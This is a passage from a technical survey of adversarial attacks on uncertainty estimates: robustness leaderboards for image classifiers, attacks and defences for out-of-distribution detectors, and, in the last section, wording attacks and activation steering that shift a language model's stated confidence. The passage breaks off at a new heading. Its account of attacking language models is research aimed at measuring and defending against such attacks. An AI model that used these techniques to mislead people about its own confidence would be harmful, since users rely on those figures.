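If the two attacks on the cat photograph in the opening section had found the extremes, with entropies of 1.05 and 0.27, the photograph's span would be 0.78. The mean uncertainty span (MUS) is the average span over all images, and a lower value is supposed to indicate a more robust model. Ledda and colleagues also report the mean of the squared spans, which penalises large spans more heavily. For example, two images with spans of 0.5 each have the same mean span as two with spans of 0.1 and 0.9, but the mean squared span is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second.

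To find the lower end of the span, the attacker uses the stabilising attack from the group's 2023 study, which favours the class that the network already predicts. To find the upper end, the attacker pushes the probabilities toward equality by minimising

L = −(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ

where K is the number of classes. This loss has a practical advantage over the entropy itself. When a network gives one class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the scores is close to zero, so an attack on the entropy could stall. The gradient of L with respect to the score of class k is pₖ − 1/K, which is still 0.9 for the winning class if there are ten classes.

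However, L and the entropy do not always agree on which of two outputs is more uncertain. For example, the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) have entropies of 0.74 and 0.64, but losses of 2.00 and 1.61. The attack would select the second output, despite its lower entropy, because it avoids the very small probability. The attack can therefore miss the true upper end of the span. It can also miss the lower end, since an image near a class boundary may allow more confidence in another class than in the predicted one. The measured span is therefore a lower limit on the true span, so a weak attack makes a model look better.

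The attacks used 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 test images per dataset, with the same budgets as RobustBench. Ledda and colleagues considered 150 steps enough because the losses had converged. But an attack's loss can converge below the highest value it could reach. In Croce and Hein's experiments, PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off at a poor value whatever the step size, while APGD went on to find a higher loss. The uncertainty leaderboard also has no equivalent of Square Attack, so it has no automatic warning when misleading gradients weaken an attack.

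### Why adversarial training might help

Ledda and colleagues support their use of adversarial training with a theoretical argument for two classes, A and B. Suppose that images which look exactly like x belong to class A with probability z. Given enough data, ordinary training minimises its loss when the network's probability for class A, α, equals z. During adversarial training, an attacker lowers the probability of each image's label by some amount β. The expected loss is then

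L = −z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best output:

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network should output 0.74 instead of 0.9, which raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training therefore makes a network underconfident, as Croce and colleagues had observed.

Ledda and colleagues draw two conclusions from this about uncertainty attacks. With two classes, entropy is highest exactly where the predicted label changes, so a network that resists label changes also keeps an underconfidence attack from reaching maximum entropy. An overconfidence attack starts from a higher entropy, so it must reduce entropy by more to reach any given low value.

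The part about underconfidence attacks depends heavily on having only two classes. With ten classes, a network could give the predicted class 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. The label is unchanged, but the entropy is 2.27, close to the maximum of log 10, or 2.30. Even with two classes, a confidence of 0.51 keeps the label and puts the entropy within 0.001 of its maximum. Preventing label changes therefore does not guarantee that the upper end of the span is low.

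The part of the theory about overconfidence attacks concerns the entropy an attacker can reach, while the span measures the distance between two entropies. A higher starting entropy does not by itself reduce this distance, and it leaves more room for the entropy to fall. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes training reaches an ideal equilibrium. They offer it as a guide for research and rely on the experiments for practical conclusions.

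The experiments also tested only adversarially trained networks, 23 in all, so a reader cannot tell how much that training narrows the span. The group's 2023 study of undefended models cannot provide the missing comparison, because it used different networks and measures.

### The order on CIFAR-10

The next table lists the 15 CIFAR-10 networks by mean span, using their RobustBench names. The scores come from the 2025 revision of the paper, a preprint submitted to the journal *Pattern Recognition*. Accuracy under attack is the lowest value recorded in RobustBench for each network. The ranks in the fifth column cover only these 15 networks.

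The last column gives the signed calibration error on clean images, which is ECE without the absolute value, so it shows the direction of the error. In the published results, positive values indicate underconfidence and negative values overconfidence, although the paper's formula as written gives the opposite sign.

| Network | Mean span | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Rank by accuracy under attack | Signed calibration error |
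|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang2021Stable | 0.149 (unreliable) | 93.73% | 64.20% | 7 | −0.01 |
| Addepalli2022Efficient_RN18 | 0.335 | 85.71% | 52.48% | 13 | 0.39 |
| Cui2023Decoupled_WRN-28-10 | 0.347 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 3 | 0.32 |
| Peng2023Robust | 0.368 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 1 | 0.27 |
| Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16 | 0.374 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 2 | 0.27 |
| Wang2023Better_WRN-28-10 | 0.380 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 4 | 0.29 |
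| Pang2022Robustness_WRN70_16 | 0.470 | 89.01% | 63.35% | 10 | 0.20 |
| Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 | 0.539 | 80.24% | 51.06% | 14 | 0.26 |
| Gowal2021Improving_70_16 | 0.555 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 6 | 0.09 |
| Rebuffi2021Fixing_70_16 | 0.560 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 5 | 0.19 |
| Sehwag2021Proxy_ResNest152 | 0.594 | 87.30% | 62.79% | 11 | 0.11 |
| Gowal2021Improving_28_10 | 0.614 | 87.50% | 63.38% | 9 | 0.10 |
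| Sehwag2021Proxy_R18 | 0.649 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 12 | 0.14 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 0.821 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 15 | 0.09 |
| Xu2023Exploring_WRN-28-10 | 0.920 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 8 | 0.15 |

Ledda and colleagues describe a slight correlation between robust accuracy and robust uncertainty, apart from some outliers. They do not give a coefficient, but the Spearman correlation can be calculated from the two sets of ranks. The squared differences add up to 318, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 318/(15 × 224), or 0.43. Leaving out both Kang2021Stable and Addepalli2022 raises it to 0.70.

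Kang2021Stable hardly reacts to either attack. Its signed calibration error stays at −0.01 under the underconfidence attack and moves only to −0.05 under the overconfidence attack. It is a neural ODE, a network that computes part of its output by solving a differential equation, and gradients are known to be unreliable in such networks. RobustBench reports a robust accuracy of 64.20 per cent for it, based on a transfer attack, which uses perturbations made on a different network, because AutoAttack had overestimated the accuracy.

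The network's average confidence on clean images is about 0.95, so an overconfidence attack can raise it only slightly. Such confident predictions give the underconfidence attack a large gradient at the output, so that attack more likely fails because the gradient becomes useless on its way back through the differential equation to the pixels. Ledda and colleagues mark the network's scores as unreliable and suggest transfer attacks as a better test. They did not run one on its entropy, so the network's true position on the leaderboard is unknown.

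The span varies a lot between images, but averaging over 8,000 images keeps the sampling error small for most of the other networks. For Gowal2021Improving_70_16, the standard deviation is 0.468, which gives a standard error of 0.005. Its lead of 0.005 over Rebuffi2021Fixing is therefore negligible, but the larger gaps in the table are not due to the choice of images. Each entry is a single trained network, so the table does not show how much retraining would change the order.

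Training methods seem to affect the span more than architecture does. Four of the networks use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, yet their mean spans range from 0.347 to 0.920. The training data also differed, and Engstrom2019Robustness, in 14th place, is the only one of the 15 trained solely on the original training images. Many of the others had augmented or synthetic data, so its low rank could be due to its training data as much as its training method.

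### The order on ImageNet

Entropy can reach log 1,000, or 6.91, on ImageNet, so the spans are larger there:

| Network | Mean span | Accuracy under attack | Rank by accuracy under attack | Signed error, clean | Signed error, overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu2023Comprehensive_ConvNeXt-L | 1.348 | 58.48% | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Liu2023Comprehensive_ConvNeXt-B | 1.613 | 55.82% | 4 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
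| Liu2023Comprehensive_Swin-L | 1.797 | 59.56% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Salman2020Do_R18 | 1.850 | 25.32% | 8 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Salman2020Do_R50 | 1.928 | 34.96% | 5 | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| Liu2023Comprehensive_Swin-B | 1.934 | 56.16% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Wong2020Fast | 2.033 | 26.24% | 7 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 2.272 | 29.22% | 6 | 0.06 | −0.20 |

The same arithmetic gives a Spearman correlation of 0.55 between the two rankings, but eight networks are too few for this to be strong evidence. Salman2020Do_R18 ranks last in accuracy under attack but fourth by mean span, ahead of a network with more than twice its accuracy.

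Ledda and colleagues conclude that transformers (attention-based networks) outperform the older ResNets if Swin-B is left out. However, they count the two ConvNeXt networks as transformers, and ConvNeXt is convolutional. The two actual transformers, Swin-L and Swin-B, rank third and sixth, with two ResNets between them. If the networks are ranked by mean squared span instead, Swin-L falls to fifth, behind Swin-B and the smaller Salman network. The table is therefore weak evidence that transformers do better in general.

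Larger networks do better in most direct comparisons. Across the two datasets, there are six pairs of smaller and larger networks, each from a single training project. The larger network has the narrower span in all except the Salman pair. The differences are often modest, such as 0.380 against 0.374 for the two Wang2023Better networks.

### How underconfidence improves a rank

The mean span has a loophole similar to ECE's. A network that always gives every class the same probability has an entropy of log K on every image, under any attack. Its span is zero, so this useless network would rank first on both datasets.

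A model developer could exploit the loophole by dividing all of a network's scores by a large number. This makes the probabilities nearly equal but leaves every predicted label the same, so the network loses no accuracy. In the cat example, dividing the attacked scores (4, 1, 0) and (1.4, 1, 0.6) by 10 reduces the span from 0.78 to about 0.015. The estimate is no harder to manipulate in any useful sense, because the entropies of all other images move closer together too. A change of 0.015 may then be enough to place the photograph above or below most of them.

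The second-placed network, Addepalli2022Efficient_RN18, looks like a mild version of this case. It has the largest signed calibration error in the table, 0.39, and one of the highest entropies on clean images. The signed errors of all the bins add up to roughly the network's accuracy minus its average confidence, so with an accuracy of 0.86, its average confidence must be about 0.47. Ledda and colleagues take its position as a sign that high-entropy models may be robust to uncertainty attacks in general. Its span may also be narrow simply because its probabilities are compressed.

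Underconfidence fits the whole CIFAR-10 order better than accuracy under attack does. Across the 14 networks that remain after excluding Kang2021Stable, whose score is unreliable, a narrow span has a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with underconfidence on clean images and 0.44 with accuracy under attack, calculated from the published tables. For example, Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 is more underconfident than Gowal2021Improving_70_16 and ranks one place above it, although its accuracy under attack is 15 points lower.

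This does not prove that underconfidence causes the narrow spans. A training method could make a network both underconfident and more stable, as the two-class theory predicts. Applying temperature scaling to every network before the attack would help separate the two explanations. If Addepalli2022 kept its position with an average confidence close to its accuracy, underconfidence would not explain its stability. Dividing each network's mean span by the spread of its entropies on clean images would also remove most of the benefit of compressed probabilities.

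The signed calibration error has its own weakness, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Suppose half of a network's predictions have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.8. The ordinary ECE is 0.20, but the signed error is zero.

The signed error is also easy to misread after an attack, because an underconfident network becomes better calibrated on average before it becomes overconfident. For Sehwag2021Proxy_R18, the overconfidence attack moved the signed error from 0.14 to 0.00, which looks like an improvement, but an attacker can still do harm by raising the confidence of the wrong predictions. Only 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 4 of the 8 ImageNet networks became overconfident on average under this attack. Ledda and colleagues treat this as evidence of natural robustness, but the count can miss harm to networks that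 started out underconfident.

### Unfamiliar images

Ledda and colleagues also tested whether six of the CIFAR-10 networks, all WideResNets, could still recognise unfamiliar images. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 outliers and used entropy to tell them apart. The outliers were either photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes absent from CIFAR-10, or handwritten digits from MNIST. The attacker altered only the outliers, with overconfidence attacks. (The caption of the paper's results table calls them underconfidence attacks, but those would have made the outliers easier to spot.)

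The table gives the AUROC without an attack and at a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Mean span | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui2023Decoupled | 0.347 | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
| Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16 | 0.374 | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| Wang2023Better_WRN-28-10 | 0.380 | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| Gowal2021Improving_70_16 | 0.555 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
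| Rebuffi2021Fixing | 0.560 | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| Xu2023Exploring | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

Before the attack, Xu2023Exploring is the best of the six networks at detecting both kinds of outlier. Under attack, its AUROC on the CIFAR-100 classes falls from 0.840 to 0.348, far below chance and the other five networks. On MNIST it falls only from 0.943 to 0.914, which is still the highest of the six. An evaluator who used only MNIST would therefore have recommended the network that performs worst on the CIFAR-100 classes under attack.

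If an operator set the entropy threshold so that Xu2023Exploring accepted 95 per cent of the familiar images, the model would also accept 69.5 per cent of the photographs from unfamiliar classes. Under attack, it would accept practically all of them. For the MNIST digits, the share accepted rises only from 20.6 to 27.4 per cent.

The difference may come from how closely the outliers resemble the training classes. Ledda and colleagues note that a helicopter shares visual features with vehicles in CIFAR-10, such as aeroplanes. A small perturbation might therefore make the network confident that a helicopter is an aeroplane, while no CIFAR-10 class resembles a handwritten digit. This would explain why the MNIST results change so little, but not why Xu2023Exploring loses so much more than the others on CIFAR-100. That model's wide span on ordinary CIFAR-10 images is consistent with the loss.

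For the other networks, the mean span is a poor guide to AUROC. On attacked MNIST digits, ranking the six by AUROC almost reverses their ranking by span, with a Spearman correlation of −0.94. Cui2023Decoupled has the narrowest span and the lowest AUROC. The order on MNIST is the same without the attack, so the attack does not explain the reversal. Underconfidence is again a plausible explanation, because a network that is already unsure about familiar images has less room to become more uncertain about unfamiliar digits.

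Ledda and colleagues single out Gowal2021Improving_70_16 and Xu2023Exploring as more sensitive than the rest to attacks on the CIFAR-100 classes. However, the AUROC of Gowal2021Improving_70_16 fell by only 0.154, the smallest drop of the six models, and it finished first. They also report AUC-PR, but the version that treats familiar images as the positive class makes the damage hard to see. Because 10 of every 11 images are familiar, a random order would score about 0.909, so Xu2023Exploring's score of 0.851 under attack is worse than random.

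Ledda and colleagues warn against using their leaderboard as "the ultimate benchmark" and call it "a general compass", because the attack they used on all the networks is not exhaustive, as Kang2021Stable shows. The results on unfamiliar images point to a separate problem that a stronger attack would not solve. Even an exact span describes only how far the entropy of a single image can move, but recognising an unfamiliar image requires comparing its entropy with that of familiar ones.

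## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs under attack

Ledda and colleagues used a classifier's entropy to recognise unfamiliar images. Entropy is one of many scores for this task, and researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection compare them. A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the input is familiar. The field's main benchmark, OpenOOD, does not include adversarial attacks. Studies that add them differ on how a detector should treat an attacked familiar image.

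### Three scores and a benchmark without an attacker

Most of the detectors below are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. The simplest score is the confidence itself, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The cat photograph in the opening section has an MSP of 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would accept it.

ODIN refines this score in three steps.

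1. Divide the network's scores by a large number, the temperature, before applying softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of the highest probability with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises this probability.
3. Run the altered image through the network and use its new highest probability as the score.

The second step tends to raise the highest probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. With a temperature of 10, the cat photograph's highest probability is 0.367, and an unfamiliar object's might be 0.366. If the second step raises these values to 0.380 and 0.369, a threshold of 0.375 separates them.

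The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) scores an image using its features, the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces, rather than its class probabilities. The score is the distance from these features to those of the k-th nearest training image, so a higher score means a less familiar image. If k is 3 and the three nearest training images lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.7. The Mahalanobis detector (MDS) instead measures the distance to the nearest class average, and gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little.

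OpenOOD runs detectors of unfamiliar inputs on the same pre-trained networks and datasets. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) explain in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that its near-OOD images differ from the training images mainly in what they show, while its far-OOD images also differ in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

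The usual measures are AUROC, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, and FPR95. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that the OpenOOD benchmark gives a false impression of covering open-world conditions because it leaves out attacks.

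### What to do with an attacked familiar image

If a classifier recognizes traffic signs, for example, its detector should flag a photograph of a mailbox even after an attacker alters it, because a mailbox belongs to none of the classes. Researchers disagree about whether the detector should also flag an altered stop sign, which does belong to one of them.

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that a familiar image stays familiar after a change too small to alter what it shows. On this view, a detector that flags a slightly altered stop sign as unfamiliar is wrong, and a car that discards the sign may fail to stop. They define a detector's error as the average of two proportions: the share of familiar images that it can be made to reject, and the share of unfamiliar images that it can be made to accept, by some perturbation within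 a set size limit.

Lorenz and colleagues also regard attacked images as altered versions of familiar ones, but they score detectors on how well they tell attacked images from clean ones, so flagging the stop sign counts as a success. Their definition also requires the attack to change which parts of the image the classifier relies on, which they check with heat maps. DeepFool, one of the attacks they use, fits this requirement poorly because it leaves many of the heat maps almost unchanged.

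An invented detector shows how much the definition matters:

| Inputs | Flagged | Correct if attacked familiar images should be flagged | Correct if they should be accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean familiar | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| 100 attacked familiar | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 attacked unfamiliar | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 185 | 275 (92%) | 195 (65%) |

The more useful definition depends on the classifier. Flagging the altered stop sign prevents a wrong action if the classifier misreads it, but only discards a right answer if the classifier still reads it correctly, as an adversarially trained one often would. Evaluators could avoid much of the dispute by reporting the two cases separately.

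### Sixteen detectors and four label attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors from OpenOOD against four attacks, all designed to change the classifier's label without taking the detector into account. FGSM and PGD have budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. Masked PGD alters only one patch, 60 by 60 pixels on ImageNet, but can change that patch by any amount.

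On ImageNet, PGD fooled the ResNet-50 classifier on 99.97 per cent of images and DeepFool on all of them, so an operator would indeed want a flag. These are the AUROC values for six of the detectors:

| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | 99.95 | 89.98 | 52.93 | 49.18 |
| RMDS (relative Mahalanobis) | 95.23 | 50.99 | 73.33 | 65.11 |
| KNN | 55.74 | 48.40 | 68.43 | 58.09 |
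| MSP | 4.08 | 22.21 | 70.45 | 60.76 |
| ODIN | 0.91 | 15.89 | 72.56 | 65.46 |
| EBO (energy score) | 0.12 | 10.64 | 74.42 | 63.79 |

Of the 16 detectors, MDS ranks first under PGD and masked PGD but last under FGSM and DeepFool. ODIN ranks first under DeepFool, and EBO, which combines the network's scores for all classes, ranks first under FGSM. The rankings under PGD and DeepFool have a Spearman correlation of −0.19, so a detector's rank under one attack barely predicts its rank under the other.

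Where each attack stops probably explains most of this. Ledda and colleagues found in 2023 that uncertainty rises while the label flips, then falls. DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, where confidence is low. PGD continues until confidence is higher than on clean images, so detectors based on class scores classify the attacked images as especially familiar.

A score with an AUROC near zero still separates attacked images from clean ones, but in the reverse order. EBO's 0.12 means that attacked images usually score higher than clean ones, so a detector that also flagged implausibly high scores would catch most of them. An attacker could respond by stopping PGD earlier.

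The 99.95 for MDS does not show that it resists an attacker who knows about it. Chen and colleagues attacked a Mahalanobis detector directly, and it failed badly at a budget of only 1/255. Lorenz and colleagues describe their own work as a common baseline and recommend adaptive attacks as the last of four levels of testing. They also advise against FGSM because it is too weak, so the FGSM column is the least informative of the four columns.

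### Unfamiliar images that pass as familiar

Under both definitions, a detector should flag an unfamiliar image even after an attack. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested this with ODIN and with a detector whose network was trained to assign equal probability to every class for unfamiliar images. The attacker chose a class and altered each unfamiliar image until the network assigned it to that class with high confidence. The detectors caught close to 85 per cent of unfamiliar images without an attack, but missed up to 99.8 per cent of attacked ones. In the study's CIFAR-10 examples, the attack raised mean confidence on unfamiliar images from 0.53 to 1.00, slightly above the 0.99 on ordinary familiar images.

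Adversarial training gave limited protection. Attacks starting from unfamiliar images reached the attacker's chosen class up to four times as often as attacks starting from familiar ones. Training on a small number of attacked unfamiliar images helped, even against kinds of image absent from training.

*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) attacks uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, altered images so that detectors classified familiar ones as unfamiliar and unfamiliar ones as familiar. Large pre-trained models were also vulnerable, including CLIP, which learns from images and text together. Ensembles of detectors and the relative Mahalanobis distance lost less performance than the alternatives.

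*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) reports that simple geometric and colour changes to unfamiliar images easily fool strong detectors. A benchmark that tests only small pixel changes within an ℓ∞ budget does not cover these attacks.

The attack objective also has to suit the detector. *ATOM* (2020), a paper on a training defence of the same name, uses one objective for detectors based on softmax confidence and others for the Mahalanobis detector and for networks with an extra output for outliers. It attacks only the unfamiliar images. Chen and colleagues attack both familiar and unfamiliar images, pushing the familiar ones toward equal class probabilities and the unfamiliar ones toward low entropy. With ten steps at 1/255, this attack raised the false positive rate of OE, a detector trained on additional outlier images, by 95.5 points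 on CIFAR-10. Their defence, ALOE, trains on attacked versions of both kinds of image, and they report that it improved AUROC under attack by 58.4 per cent on CIFAR-10.

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari et al., 2024) used a much stronger attack, a version of PGD that ran for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. It altered familiar images to look unfamiliar to the detector and unfamiliar images to look familiar. One of the tests was novelty detection, in which a single class counts as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. On this test, the CLIP-based method EXOE had an average AUROC of 86.5 over 11 datasets without an attack and 0.3 with one. An AUROC of 0.3 means that the detector rated nearly every attacked unfamiliar image as more familiar than nearly every attacked familiar one.

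They also compared seven methods on ordinary OOD detection, with a budget of 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP on a vision transformer | 99.5 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PLP (uses CLIP) | 98.4 | 0.1 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| ALOE | 97.8 | 5.0 | 79.3 | 24.9 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 69.1 | 87.7 | 54.8 |
| RODEO | 93.2 | 69.5 | 88.1 | 64.7 |
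| ATOM | 82.7 | 24.4 | 91.6 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial training without outliers | 80.5 | 18.9 | 70.0 | 12.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the methods' rankings on clean images and under attack have a Spearman correlation of −0.68. The methods that lead on clean images have no adversarial training and fail completely under attack. ALOE does little better, although it is trained adversarially. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute some of their lower-than-published results to using a larger attack budget and attacking every test image.

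The RODEO paper proposes generating artificial outliers that resemble the familiar images and training the network to put them in an extra class. In its novelty detection tests on six datasets, with the same adversarial training, average AUROC under PGD depended heavily on the outliers: 7.1 with random noise, 36.5 with ImageNet photographs and 65.6 with RODEO's images. But on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet photographs did almost as well as RODEO's images (69.3 against 70.2), so RODEO's gain over them comes from datasets that look less like ImageNet.

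RODEO's AUROC under attack averaged 63.5 across all 11 datasets, but it was well below chance on two of them, at 33.8 on house numbers and 14.9 on photographs of industrial products.

### An average over six conditions

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) counts attacked familiar images as familiar, as Chen and colleagues do. Its defence, SaGD, trains on attacked images so that each class forms a compact group of features, then uses a nearest-neighbour score. The paper ranks methods by their average performance over clean images and five attacks: PGD, FGSM, FAB, the Carlini–Wagner attack and Jitter, which adds noise to the attack objective. Each attack uses ten steps and a budget of 8/255.

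The AUROC values on CIFAR-100 for three defences are:

| Method | Clean | PGD | Jitter | FAB | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaGD | 87.26 | 88.13 | 88.15 | 87.88 | 86.78 | 87.32 | 87.59 |
| ATOM | 79.31 | 78.48 | 80.53 | 82.71 | 81.01 | 78.68 | 80.12 |
| ATD | 82.90 | 66.18 | 80.07 | 82.90 | 76.37 | 76.06 | 77.41 |

SaGD scores higher under four of the five attacks than without any attack, so an attacker could do better by leaving the images unchanged than by using any of those four. FAB doesn't change ATD's score, so the average in effect counts ATD's clean result twice. Averaging counts these failed attacks as evidence of robustness, but a real attacker would use only the most effective attack.

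The results for ATOM suggest that these attacks are weak tests of a detector. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and a budget of 8/255, PGD lowered ATOM's AUROC from 79.3 to 78.5 in the tests of Li and colleagues, but from 91.6 to 3.6 in those of Mirzaei and colleagues. The two studies used different unfamiliar datasets and perhaps differently trained copies of ATOM, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points. The number of steps and the objective of the attack are more plausible reasons. Mirzaei and colleagues attacked the score that decides whether an image is familiar, while Li and colleagues used attacks from a standard library and describe none aimed at SaGD's nearest-neighbour distance.

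Li and colleagues report that SaGD keeps an AUROC of at least 93 on CIFAR-10 under what they call adaptive attacks, APGD and AutoAttack. Neither attack is designed around SaGD's defence, so these tests cannot establish that SaGD is robust, although it may be.

Even when every attack works as intended, detectors can rank differently by their average score than by their score on their worst attack. In the ImageNet results of Lorenz and colleagues, MDS has the highest average over the four attacks, 73.0 against 71.2 for RMDS. On each detector's worst attack, RMDS ranks first with 51.0 and MDS second with 49.2, which is below chance.

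### A smoothing defence and its adaptive test

ROSS, the defence of Stoica and colleagues, needs no retraining. Like the median smoothing of Kopetzki and colleagues, it works on noisy copies of an image: it uses an existing detector to score 25 of them and takes the median m. It also measures how much the scores vary, using their median absolute deviation d. The final score is

ROSS = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/d)

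where t is a threshold that 95 per cent of familiar images exceed and λ is a small constant. If m is at or below t, the score is simply m. Above t, the image gets a bonus that grows as its scores become more stable. With t = 0.6, m = 0.8 and λ = 0.05, the result is 1.0 when d is 0.05 and 1.8 when d is 0.01.

Stoica and colleagues run two attacks separately. One lowers the scores of familiar images, and the other raises the scores of unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over the OOD datasets. PRO is an earlier defence that perturbs each input to lower its score, and fDBD is a detector based on the distance to class boundaries.

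| Detector | Scores lowered, 2/255 | Scores raised, 2/255 | Scores lowered, 8/255 | Scores raised, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.44 | 57.81 | 27.89 | 3.76 |
| ODIN | 69.08 | 52.57 | 24.81 | 5.62 |
| PRO with fDBD | 82.65 | 74.88 | 54.11 | 19.62 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 80.98 | 81.02 | 59.10 | 58.81 |

PRO with fDBD leads at 2/255 when the attacker lowers scores, but ROSS leads when the attacker raises them. ROSS is the more balanced defence, but at 8/255 its FPR95 against raised scores is 82 per cent, so an operator would accept about four in five unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, ROSS with fDBD has AUROCs of 42.6 and 44.7. A detector that gave every image the same score would have an AUROC of 50 under any attack, higher than every detector in that comparison. These AUROCs would presumably be lower still if the attacker altered both kinds of image at once, as Mirzaei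 and colleagues did.

ROSS's ranking depends on the amount of noise. With GEN, an entropy-based score, and a low noise standard deviation of 0.025, its AUROC on clean CIFAR-10 data is 91.2, but this falls to 18.9 when an attacker raises scores with an 8/255 perturbation. At the chosen noise level of 0.1, the AUROC falls from 84.7 to 54.3. At 0.25, it falls only from 58.8 to 50.5, mainly because the detector was already close to guessing before the attack.

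Set out side by side, the five evaluations differ in almost every choice that affects the ranking:

| Evaluation | Attacked familiar image counts as | Images attacked | Target of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | familiar | both kinds | the detector's score |
| Lorenz and colleagues | something to flag | familiar only | the label |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | familiar | both kinds | the detector's score |
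| Li and colleagues | familiar | both kinds | standard library attacks |
| Stoica and colleagues | familiar | one kind at a time | the score before smoothing |

The last entry matters for judging ROSS because the main attacks on it follow the gradient of the underlying detector and do not account for the noise, the median or the stability bonus. Stoica and colleagues argue that the underlying score gives a more precise gradient than an average over noisy copies. They also ran one adaptive attack that targeted ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with five noisy copies, and it was weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher.

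That result is better evidence of a weak adaptive attack than of a strong defence. An attacker who knows how ROSS works can start from the perturbation the standard attack found and keep only changes that mislead ROSS further, so a well-built adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as the standard one.

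## Stated confidence in large language models

The detectors in the previous section need access to a network's internals, but many commercial interfaces to language models return only text, so users ask the model to write its confidence next to its answer, as in "B, 80%". An attacker can target this stated confidence, also called verbal confidence, without access to the model's weights or probabilities. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that small changes of wording usually lowered mean confidence by only a few points but often changed the answer. The rankings of models and of methods for asking for confidence depended on the attack.

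### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" with a stated confidence of 90 per cent. That figure is one estimate of the model's confidence. A second uses the probability that the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.7, an evaluator who can see the probabilities might put the confidence at 0.7. A third uses agreement between repeated answers. If the evaluator asks ten times, with some randomness in the output, and gets "Canberra" six times, this estimate is 0.6.

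Token probabilities mix certainty about the fact with certainty about the wording. A model that is equally likely to begin with "Canberra" or "The capital" divides its probability between them, although both lead to the same answer. Measuring agreement between answers requires several queries and a judgment about whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Stated confidence requires only one query and the text of the response, but it need not match either of the other measures.

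*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined the parts of a small language model that produce its stated confidence. When the researchers replaced the model's answer with a plausible wrong one, these parts responded much as they did to the right one. The paper concludes that stated confidence depends on the answer the model has committed to and hardly at all on whether that answer is correct. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations raised or lowered its stated confidence roughly in proportion to the pattern's strength. Someone who controls the weights can therefore adjust stated confidence almost directly.

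### Attacks that lower stated confidence

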